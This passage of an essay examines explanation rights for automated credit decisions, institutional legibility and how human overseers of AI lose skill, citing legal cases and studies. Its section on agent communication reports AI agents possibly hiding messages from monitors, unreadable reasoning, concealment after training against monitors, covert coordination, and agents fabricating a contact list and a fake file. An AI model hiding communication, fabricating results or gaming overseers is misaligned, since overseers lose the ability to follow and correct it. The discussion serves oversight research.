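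This is good advice for helping someone understand a decision, but the expert was trying to solve a different problem. A simple explanation can be false, and the customer can't tell unless she or somebody else has more detailed evidence. The court also had to address Dun & Bradstreet's claim that such evidence was a trade secret. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that trade secrets can lead to closed proceedings instead of a refusal to disclose. The company must show the disputed material to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs how much the customer may see. This is better than what happened in *Loomis*, where the judges who used the defendant's score couldn't see how the company had calculated it.

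The case also shows how slowly the right can work. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, but the authority that should have enforced the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet owed her no further information. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian court's ruling.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds a right that can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply if another EU law already gives her the same right. It therefore matters most when the GDPR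 doesn't apply, as when a loan officer looks at a score but really makes up his own mind. Leaseurope, the trade association of Europe's leasing companies, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the AI Act, but apparently not Article 86. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Chapter III rules for classifying and controlling such systems until 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for provisions without their own date, so Article 86 formally applies already.

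It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. A lender could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes credit.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, the act could mean that a bank never owes explanations under Article 86 for a model it bought in 2026 and left unchanged. It is also unclear whether a model that constantly revises its own rules has changed its design.

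| Law | Who owes reasons to whom | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administrative law | Federal agencies, to people they refuse and to the public when they make rules | With the decision or rule | A court can set it aside and send it back |
| US credit law | Lenders, to applicants they refuse | Usually within 30 days of a complete application, or on request | Damages, or action by regulators |
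| GDPR | Whoever takes the automated decision, to the person it affects | Usually within a month of a request | Complaint to a data protection authority, court order, compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using high-risk AI, to people affected by their decisions | On request | Complaint to the national authority, which can apply penalties set by national law |

### One refusal

Suppose that the baker runs her shop in her own name and asks for a loan of 20,000. Her bank's model starts from 420 points. It adds 30 for each year of trading, up to five years, and 90 if a commercial database shows that she has paid suppliers on time. It then subtracts one point for each percent of her credit card limit that she is using. The bank lends to anyone with at least 500 points. She has traded for a year, has no supplier record and is using 40% of her limit:

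420 + 30 + 0 − 40 = 410

An American bank that denies a business owner credit might give her three accurate reasons: a short time in business, no record of paying suppliers, and a high card balance. But the bank doesn't have to tell her how much each one mattered, so she might spend her savings on paying off the card even if the balance had little effect on the decision.

| What she changes | New score | Result |
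|---|---|---|
| Pays off her card | 450 | Refused |
| Trades for three more years | 500 | Accepted |
| Gets a supplier record | 500 | Accepted |

The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would include the results in this table. She would learn that a supplier record was enough, and she might be able to point out that her flour merchant gives her credit but doesn't report it to the database. If a loan officer made the decision, Article 86 might also entitle her to know how large a part the score played.

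If she had set up a company, she would have fewer rights in Europe. The GDPR protects only individuals' personal data, and the AI Act's credit category covers only assessments of individuals. If the bank assessed only the company, neither law would entitle her to an explanation. Many of the new firms behind the fall in lending would therefore have no right to reasons in Europe. The American act does cover business credit, with looser rules for larger firms.

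A regulator can learn much more about a bank's decision than the applicant can. A data protection authority investigating her complaint can demand the formula and check whether the bank really used it. A banking supervisor can collect every application that a lender received and look for patterns. After customers complained in 2019 that women got lower limits on Apple's credit card than their husbands did, New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised how the bank had dealt with customers' questions.

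But neither the baker nor a regulator looking at a single lender would find out why lending had fallen across the country. Suppose two years ago only two of the ten lenders asked for a supplier record, and now all ten do. She could apply to all ten and get ten true explanations without learning that eight of them would have judged her differently two years ago. Or suppose the cut-off was 400 points before the capital rule made small loans less profitable. Her 410 points would have been enough then, but an explanation of how the bank used her data needn't tell her so.

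To tell whether lending fell because fewer new firms deserve credit, somebody has to know how many of the refused firms would have repaid their loans. The bank doesn't know, because it never lent to them. All three possible causes of the fall could produce the same letter to the baker.

Explanations of single decisions would have missed a harm caused by software that many American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients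 among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could have truthfully told any one patient that the software expected his care to cost little, but to find the problem, the researchers had to compare the scores of thousands of patients with their actual health.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

Experiments have mostly failed to show that an explanation would help someone like a loan officer decide when to overrule a model's recommendation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further, and it made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

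Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone came to a similar conclusion in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. Both works largely concern AI systems that are now old, and the explanations those systems gave were often highlighted words or short summaries.

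Newer systems can write fluent explanations, which may make the problem worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses. People relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether those responses were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation was inconsistent, presumably because the inconsistencies gave them a reason to be suspicious.

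A study of loan decisions is closer to the baker's case. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), by Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju, reports an experiment in which about 300 people judged loan applications with an AI adviser. Some could explore the adviser's reasoning on a dashboard, and others could ask about it in a chat. The chat gave people a somewhat better understanding of the adviser and more trust in it, but both groups often followed it when it was wrong. People followed wrong advice even more when a language model ran the chat. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

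Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

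Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues showed this in five studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). An AI system told people which exit a maze led to. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the system also showed them a route they could easily follow.

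The baker can check a claim about her opening date in the same way, and has a strong reason to, but she can't check a claim that new bakeries often fail. The experiments also tested people who were deciding whether to follow advice, mostly volunteers with little at stake, so they are weaker evidence about someone contesting a decision about herself or an auditor with weeks to spend on a case. They still give lawmakers a reason to ask for evidence that people can test, rather than judge an explanation by whether readers say it helped.

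### What a duty to explain systems would contain

For parliament to learn why lending fell, somebody would have to owe it an explanation of the credit system. The ten lenders can't supply this separately, since none of them sees the others' applications. The duty would have to make each lender report to one body, such as the central bank, and make that body answer to parliament. The following would be a reasonable minimum:

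- What each model predicts, which proxy it uses for that, and who chose it.
- How many applicants each lender accepted and refused, by age of firm, size of loan and region, with the same figures for earlier years.
- Which data and software the lenders share, so that people can see when ten models amount to one.
- A dated record of every important change to the models, the cut-offs and the capital rule, with the reason given at the time and a working copy of the earlier version.
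- A forecast of what would happen if parliament changed the rule, made beforehand and compared later with the result.

The second and third items could reveal the shared reliance on supplier records. The fourth would show whether the cut-offs rose when the capital rule changed, and an examiner could run this year's applications through the older models to see how many they would have accepted.

To find out whether the refused firms deserved credit, lenders would have to make some loans that their models reject. Suppose that lending to young firms is profitable as long as fewer than 6% of them default. If one bank lends to 200 randomly chosen firms from those it had narrowly refused, and 8 default, the rate is 4%, but with so few loans the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If all ten banks lend to 100 such firms each, and 40 of the 1,000 default, the likely range narrows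 to between about 3% and 5%, and parliament can be fairly sure that the models are turning away good borrowers. At 20,000 per loan, the banks would lose at most 800,000 in total on the defaults, and would earn interest on the other 960 loans.

Parts of such a duty already exist. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must assess the risks they create for society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. American mortgage lenders have reported individual applications and their outcomes since 1990. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston combined these reports with further information from lenders and concluded in 1992 that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Because the data existed, other economists were able to dispute how the researchers had handled them.

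Getting lenders to report on loans to small firms has proved harder. Congress told them in 2010 to report on applications from small businesses, but the CFPB finished the rule only in 2023. The rule required lenders to report how long each applicant had been in business and the reasons for any refusal, which is much of what parliament would need in the credit case. The bureau then postponed the rule several times, and in November 2025 it proposed to drop the requirement to report reasons for refusal.

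Lenders would object that reports like these expose their trade secrets. They could give the full version to the central bank in confidence, as companies now do with courts under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and parliament could publish the totals. But if only the central bank sees the details, and it relies on its own supervisory model to read them, members of parliament would gain little. They would need a few analysts of their own with the same access and the ability to rerun the models.

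The duty would also need a penalty that doesn't depend on a baker going to court. In the spirit of *Chenery*, an important change to a model or to the capital rule could take no effect until its operator has recorded a reason that an examiner can test. Lenders couldn't do this for changes made many times a day, so they would have to combine them, perhaps monthly.

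## Institutions designed to stay understandable to people

Making lenders combine their changes into monthly batches would improve their explanations and also give people time to examine the credit system. On one view, keeping the world understandable depends mainly on designing institutions this way, because once people can no longer follow a system, it is too late to explain it to them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, so that people can still navigate the law, institutional processes and science on their own. They give the idea one sentence and don't say how to measure understandability or enforce the requirement. It matters a lot whether the requirement applies to systems or to outputs, because nobody can fully follow what happens inside a large AI model, but people can understand a statute the model drafted if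 it is short and clear. A parliament could therefore meet much of the requirement by refusing to pass any bill that its own lawyers couldn't explain without an AI system's help. A scientific journal could ask whoever submitted a machine-written proof to teach it to a referee.

One reason to act early is that some systems have no short explanation. If lending fell because ten models made thousands of small adjustments in response to one another, any account brief enough for members of parliament to read might leave out much of what mattered. Another reason is cost. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect shared infrastructure for monitoring AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, to be cheaper to build now, and expensive or impossible to add once large numbers of agents are at work.

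An explanation after the event can still come in time. Investigators worked out much of what had happened in the Flash Crash within five months because they had detailed trading records.

### Simpler rules

A limit on the length of laws would be easy to enforce but might not make them understandable. A one-line statute could require lenders to hold whatever amount of capital the supervisory model calculates, and nobody could learn from it what a lender had to do.

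Rules also become hard to follow when their conditions interact. A rule with 5 yes-or-no conditions can distinguish 32 kinds of case, and one with 20 can distinguish more than a million. The baker's bank avoids this by adding up separate points for each factor, so she can work out how many points another year of trading would add without considering her card balance. A law could require scores used for important decisions to be calculated this way.

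Such a limit may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) examined COMPAS, the score in the *Loomis* case. COMPAS, which can use up to 137 pieces of information about a defendant, correctly predicted whether people would reoffend about 65% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. But reoffending is hard to predict by any method, and complex models may be much more accurate than simple ones in tasks such as detecting card fraud.

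Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the case for simple rules in banking in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). A physicist who wanted to predict a frisbee's path would need to know its speed, its spin and the wind. A dog can catch it by running so that the angle at which it sees the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought bank regulators were attempting the physics, and they measured how far the rulebooks had grown:

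| Rulebook | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall Act (United States) | 1933 | 37 |
| Dodd-Frank Act (United States) | 2010 | 848 |
| Basel I (international) | 1988 | 30 |
| Basel II (international) | 2004 | 347 |
| Basel III (international) | 2010 | 616 |

They estimated that the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital ratio had risen from single figures to over 200 million.

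Haldane and Madouros also compared two measures of safety for about 100 large banks before the 2008 crisis. The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total assets. The risk-weighted ratio is calculated the same way but counts safer assets at less than their full value. The simpler leverage ratio better distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived.

Complex rules can do worse than simple ones because they require people to estimate many numbers from limited experience. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal calculated that a standard method for choosing the best mix of 25 investments would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat dividing the money equally.

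Simple rules are also easier for outsiders to check. Under a 3% leverage rule, a bank with assets of 1,000 needs capital of 30, which a journalist can confirm from its accounts. But the bank needs the same 30 whether it holds government bonds or loans to failing companies, so the rule gives it a reason to take more risk. Many of the banks in the comparison had faced no leverage limit before the crisis, and the leverage ratio might have predicted failure less well if they had been trying to get around a limit. International regulators settled on both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio, which gives outsiders a simple check but leaves the long rulebook in place.

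### Parts that people can examine separately

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon observed that many complex systems consist of parts whose members interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. People can study such a system one part at a time. They would have to study 45 pairs if ten lending models could all react directly to one another, but just ten links if each model could communicate only with the central bank, using a published set of messages.

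Separating the parts of a system can also make it less disruptive to stop one of them. Since 2019, the largest British banks have had to keep everyday banking in a separate company from most of their investment banking, so people should still be able to make payments if the investment bank fails.

But examining each part isn't enough, because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, as Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Agents may also influence one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software. The programs had no channel to communicate, but each could respond to the others' prices.

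Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations test their agents together in a shared simulation before using them. The central bank could run the ten lending models on the same invented applicants and see whether any young firm got a loan. This test would probably have revealed their shared reliance on supplier records, but it becomes outdated as the models and the market change.

### Time to review, and dates when rules end

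If each of the ten lending models changes its rules ten times a day, examiners face 3,000 changes in a 30-day month. Twenty examiners, each working 150 hours a month, could spend one hour on each change. If each lender combined its changes into one monthly batch, the same staff would have 300 hours for each batch. They could run the new version on old applications and find out which applicants it would now refuse. A batch of 300 changes would be harder to examine than a single change, but probably not 300 times harder.

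Reid and colleagues suggest running a system only as fast as its reviewers can check its work. An organisation would track how long approvals wait, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. If the reviewers were overloaded, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause its less important agents or find more reviewers.

Pauses can also come after a decision. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price the company no longer allows. A cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel the deal.

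Waiting can be dangerous in an emergency such as a bank run. The law could let the central bank change a rule immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the central bank justified keeping it. More generally, an expiry date removes a rule that nobody can defend, which would ordinarily stay in force until somebody organised a campaign against it.

Expiry dates are less useful if lawmakers don't know what they are renewing. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act let American intelligence agencies obtain business records, and Congress gave it an expiry date. From 2006, the government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed it more than once after that, although many members knew little or nothing about the programme. When the law came up for renewal in 2015, critics were able to get Congress to end the bulk collection only because Edward Snowden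 had revealed it in 2013.

Too many expiry dates would also defeat the purpose. A parliament with 500 rules that each last five years has to review 100 a year, and will probably renew most of them without much thought. It would do better to reserve expiry dates for the rules and systems that matter most.

### Describing a bank well enough to close it

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, it consisted of almost 3,000 legal entities, and administrators spent years working out who owed what to whom. In response, the Dodd-Frank Act required large banks to write resolution plans, known as living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without wrecking the financial system. To write one, a bank has to find out which of its companies run its computers, where its cash is and which services its customers can't do without.

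The early plans were poor. In August 2014, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, criticised the plans of 11 large banks for relying on unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and others would behave. They also said the banks had failed to make, or even identify, the changes needed for an orderly bankruptcy. In April 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Four fixed the problems by the end of the year, but Wells Fargo didn't, so the agencies restricted its expansion until it produced an adequate plan in 2017.

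The penalty gave banks a reason to take the plans seriously, but in 2024 the agencies still found weaknesses in four of the eight largest banks' plans for winding down their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on things like interest rates or share prices).

A plan that satisfies regulators may still go unused. The Swiss authorities had prepared a plan for winding up Credit Suisse, but when the bank got into trouble in March 2023, they arranged for UBS to buy it instead. The Swiss finance minister said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Living wills are evidence that regulators can make a complex organisation describe itself, but weaker evidence that anyone can safely act on the description.

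The operator of a critical AI system could be required to give the public a similar plan. The plan for the credit system would list what the supervisory model does and which services depend on it, and explain how lending would continue for a month without the model.

### People who can explain the system and take over from it

Reid and colleagues recommend that each AI agent have a named owner who oversees how it is set up and how it behaves. Similarly, British banks have had to tell regulators since 2016 which senior manager is responsible for each main part of the business. In 2023, regulators fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620. He hadn't made sure that TSB properly supervised a supplier before the bank moved to a new computer system in 2018, and the move went badly wrong.

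A named manager may be responsible for a system without understanding it, so the law would also have to require evidence that her team can explain it. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. Organisations would measure the reviewers' accuracy and speed. A regulator could also ask the team to predict the model's decisions on 50 unfamiliar applications before running it on them. A team that did no better than someone who knew only the overall approval rate would need help, even if its explanations sounded confident.

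The team also needs to practise running the service without AI, since unused skills may fade. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers restored power within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

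People can stay in practice without switching off every AI system. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people. If loan officers decided one application in 50 from start to finish, they would keep some of their skill, and the bank would have a set of human decisions to compare with the model's.

### When AI agents stop using readable language

Readable rules won't help much if the systems applying them coordinate in ways that people can't follow. Today's agents mostly communicate in human language because developers trained the underlying models on human writing. Reid and colleagues describe several ways this could change. Agents rewarded for completing tasks quickly may develop compressed signals that work better than sentences. A habit that happens to succeed may spread through a group of agents and become standard. Agents may also learn to hide messages in innocent-looking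 text if monitoring gets in the way of their goals.

Only the last of these involves evading oversight, but any of them could leave people unable to follow the agents' work. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to stop the drift or the job of keeping communication readable. Reid and colleagues also note that Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable 5 discusses a tendency to produce unreadable reasoning after training to improve its performance. They credit Schroeder de Witt and colleagues with identifying the basic tension that shorthand and unwritten conventions help agents coordinate efficiently but make their communication harder for people to read.

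The simplest remedy is to make agents pass work to each other on standard forms. To apply for a lower capital requirement, a lender's model would have to send the supervisory model a form stating the change, the reason, the evidence and the date. If a field were empty, the supervisory model would stop and request the missing information. An examiner could then follow the exchange without reading everything the models had written. But the stated reason might be false, as with any explanation an AI system gives.

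Another system could paraphrase each message before delivering it, which would remove many, but not all, hidden signals. Reid and colleagues also advise developers not to reward agents for scoring well with the systems that monitor their readability, because doing so could lead to the kind of concealment that OpenAI found in its experiment on cheating.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether agents apply a term in the same way to the same events, certifies the terms on which they rarely disagree, and restricts their reasoning to those terms. Later tests can detect changes in meaning. The method reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with language models.

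The method shows that the agents agree with each other, which doesn't guarantee that people know what the agents' terms mean. Two lending models could both call any firm without a supplier record an "unreliable firm". Parliament's analysts could take the same test by labelling a few hundred firms themselves. The central bank could then certify only the terms that the analysts and the models apply in the same way.

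Plain language isn't enough either. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. According to Reid and colleagues, other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, might have helped more than clearer messages.

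Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go further and argue that agents can coordinate in ways that look just like harmless interaction, even to someone who sees every message. People would then have to look for signs of coordination in the results, such as ten lenders tightening their terms in the same week.

### Building understanding into the software

Zhu and colleagues propose organising an AI system so that people learn from it as it works. In an ordinary workflow, one part of the system produces a result, another checks it, and people use it. Zhu and colleagues add a part for learning and exploration, along with shared records that connect production, checking, use and learning. The records include failed attempts, test results, assumptions and known limits as well as finished work.

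The designers start by specifying who needs to understand what, and why, how to test that understanding, how much to spend on it and who may revise the requirement. For the credit system, they might require that parliament's analysts can use the central bank's records to predict roughly how a change in the capital rule would affect loans to young firms.

Zhu and colleagues suggest five arrangements for meeting such requirements:

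- People study and reconstruct the system's work on a separate schedule, so that the work needn't wait for them.
- A simpler model, kept alongside the real one, helps people explore what it does.
- People compare the likely results of different goals before anyone changes the system's actual goal.
- Engineers, officials and the public get different explanations based on the same evidence.
- A team taking over a system shows that it can find and combine the expertise it needs.

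People then pass what they learn to whoever can act on it. If the analysts found a fault in the supervisory model, they would send the model back for repair and checking. If they came to think that the central bank was pursuing the wrong goal, parliament would have to decide whether to change that goal.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the separate schedule lets an organisation under pressure postpone learning indefinitely. They recommend setting a checkpoint before the next decision that requires understanding. Parliament could, for example, refuse to extend the supervisory model's authority until its analysts had passed their test.

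The second arrangement accepts that the real model may be too complex to follow, so it is weaker than a requirement that AI systems themselves be understandable. Zhu and colleagues prefer an understandable model whenever one can do the job. They also warn that a simple model can predict what a complex one will do without being right about the world. If the lender's model wrongly treats young firms as bad risks, a simple model that predicts its decisions perfectly will make the same mistake.

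So far, these are proposals. Zhu and colleagues tested them only by working through two imaginary cases, one about an energy technology and the other about public investment, and didn't measure whether the designs improved anyone's understanding. They acknowledge that judging their own designs may have biased them.

### Legible to whom

The political scientist James Scott warned in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that making a system legible can damage it. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted forests whose timber they could easily count, so foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well. Later generations did much worse, with losses of 20–30% in some places, because the clearing had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile. Villagers also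 lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the officials' tables had left out.

Scott found the same pattern in surnames, land registers and planned villages. States made people easier to tax, conscript and control, and in doing so often destroyed practical knowledge that nobody had written down. Something similar could happen in the credit case. If the law required every lender to use the same simple points score, parliament would understand lending better, but a loan officer who knew that the baker's shop had a queue every morning could no longer consider that.

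The usual reply is that Scott was describing rulers who made the public legible to themselves, whereas the aim here is to make institutions legible to the public. Scott recognised that states also use legibility for good purposes such as public health, and he thought the worst disasters required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. People who understand their institutions are better able to resist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that AI agents' decisions should be understandable to affected outsiders as well as to operators and users. It distinguishes this from auditability, which requires only that someone can reconstruct what an agent did.

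In practice, the two kinds of legibility are hard to separate. To examine the lenders, the central bank would collect details of every application, which would also reveal much about borrowers. The law would have to restrict the bank to using the data for examining lenders.

Information open to everyone may be most useful to those who are already powerful. The Indian state of Karnataka computerised about 20 million land records in a project called Bhoomi, partly to free farmers from corrupt village officials. Solomon Benjamin and colleagues argued in a 2007 study that the system had increased bribes and helped large developers acquire land around Bangalore, because the developers were better able to use the records. A published model of the credit system might likewise help a bank's lawyers more than it helps the baker, unless she has an organisation with its own analysts.

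Jones suggests involving the people a system will affect while its designers are still deciding what problem to solve, which data to use and what counts as success. Shopkeepers might have warned the lenders that many small suppliers don't report to the commercial database. Zhu and colleagues caution that a single shared account can become the official interpretation, and that independent accounts may be needed to challenge it.

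A simple rule can also leave room for local knowledge. The law could let loan officers approve up to 5% of the loans that would be refused under the points score, provided they recorded why. If these loans defaulted no more often than other loans to similar firms, parliament would have evidence that the officers knew something the score didn't include.

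## Whether people are losing the ability to understand

Monthly batches of changes and dated records are useful only if somebody can understand them. The central bank needs examiners who can tell a sensible change to a lending model from a harmful one, and parliament needs analysts who can challenge the examiners. Those who think formal power will stop giving people real control expect such experts to become scarce, because AI will take over the work that used to train them. Others expect societies to keep enough of these experts or train more in time. Researchers have begun to collect evidence, mostly from experiments on individuals.

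### Why overseers lose their skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic mechanism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, whose main task is to take over when something goes wrong. But taking over requires skills that fade without practice. The operator also knows less about the plant's current state than someone running it by hand would, and finds it hard to pay attention when almost nothing happens.

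Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her time had learned by running plants manually, experience their successors would never get. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

Some skills fade more than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. These skills are closer to those people need to diagnose a problem in a credit market. According to a column republished in The Straits Times as *Why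 it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, some airlines have pilots fly by hand now and then and teach them how the automation can fail.

An overseer can get worse at catching mistakes while results improve. Suppose a loan officer checks 10,000 of a model's decisions a year. At first, 500 are wrong and she catches 60% of them, so 200 mistakes get through. Later, an improved model makes only 10 mistakes. She is out of practice and catches 20%, so 8 get through. Borrowers are much better off, but she now catches two mistakes a year instead of 300. Her loss of skill matters if the remaining mistakes are far more harmful, if the model suddenly develops a fault, or if parliament wants to replace the model and asks her how lending ought to work.

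### Overseeing AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's idea to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, approving its steps and watching for harm, and the agent produces text faster than she can read it. Many users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As people do less of the task themselves, they also lose the knowledge they would need to notice a bad step.

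Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's operators didn't face. A system trained on people's approval may learn to make bad proposals look good, as Christiano suggests in his account of proxies, and tired overseers would make this easier. The next users would get confident summaries that are easy to skim, and would check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show it happening in a system in use.

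The rest of their evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from older kinds of automation, some from short experiments, and some from programmers describing how tedious it is to supervise an agent. They also cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people while they wrote essays with a language model. That study had 54 participants, and people whose brains work less hard during a task haven't necessarily lost the ability to do it.

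They propose that an overseer should record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. An examiner at the central bank, for example, would write down whether the capital rule needed changing, and why, before reading the supervisory model's advice. This would make her less likely to drift towards the model's answer, and auditors could later compare it with hers. At important moments, the software would prompt her to state what assumption her approval rested on, or what evidence would change her mind.

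Employers would also have to rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that nobody approved output they benefited from. They would also have to look for warning signs, such as reviews getting quicker while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several of these measures because some, such as breaks and audits, can work even when an overseer's judgement is already failing.

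Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals have drawbacks. Measuring how long people spend on a review is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff could defeat the measure by waiting a minute before they click. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues leave the question of how well the proposals work for AI agents to other researchers.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. But organisations can adapt too, as airlines did when they dealt with pilots' lack of practice without waiting for each pilot to notice it.

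### Skills that people never learn

The next generation of examiners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment connected with Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this on 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a tool for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

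The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while those with AI typically ran into one.

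The results differed greatly depending on how people used the assistant:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
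| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Programmers who ask about concepts may be more curious and might have scored well anyway. The experiment took about an hour and covered one tool that nobody needed for their job. The experiment is good evidence that people can finish a task without learning what it would have taught them. Members of a profession could still make up the loss by returning to the subject later. Shen and Tamkin say that longer studies in real companies are needed.

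In an early trial run of the study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. A bank that tells its loan officers to keep in practice by deciding some cases without AI may have the same problem.

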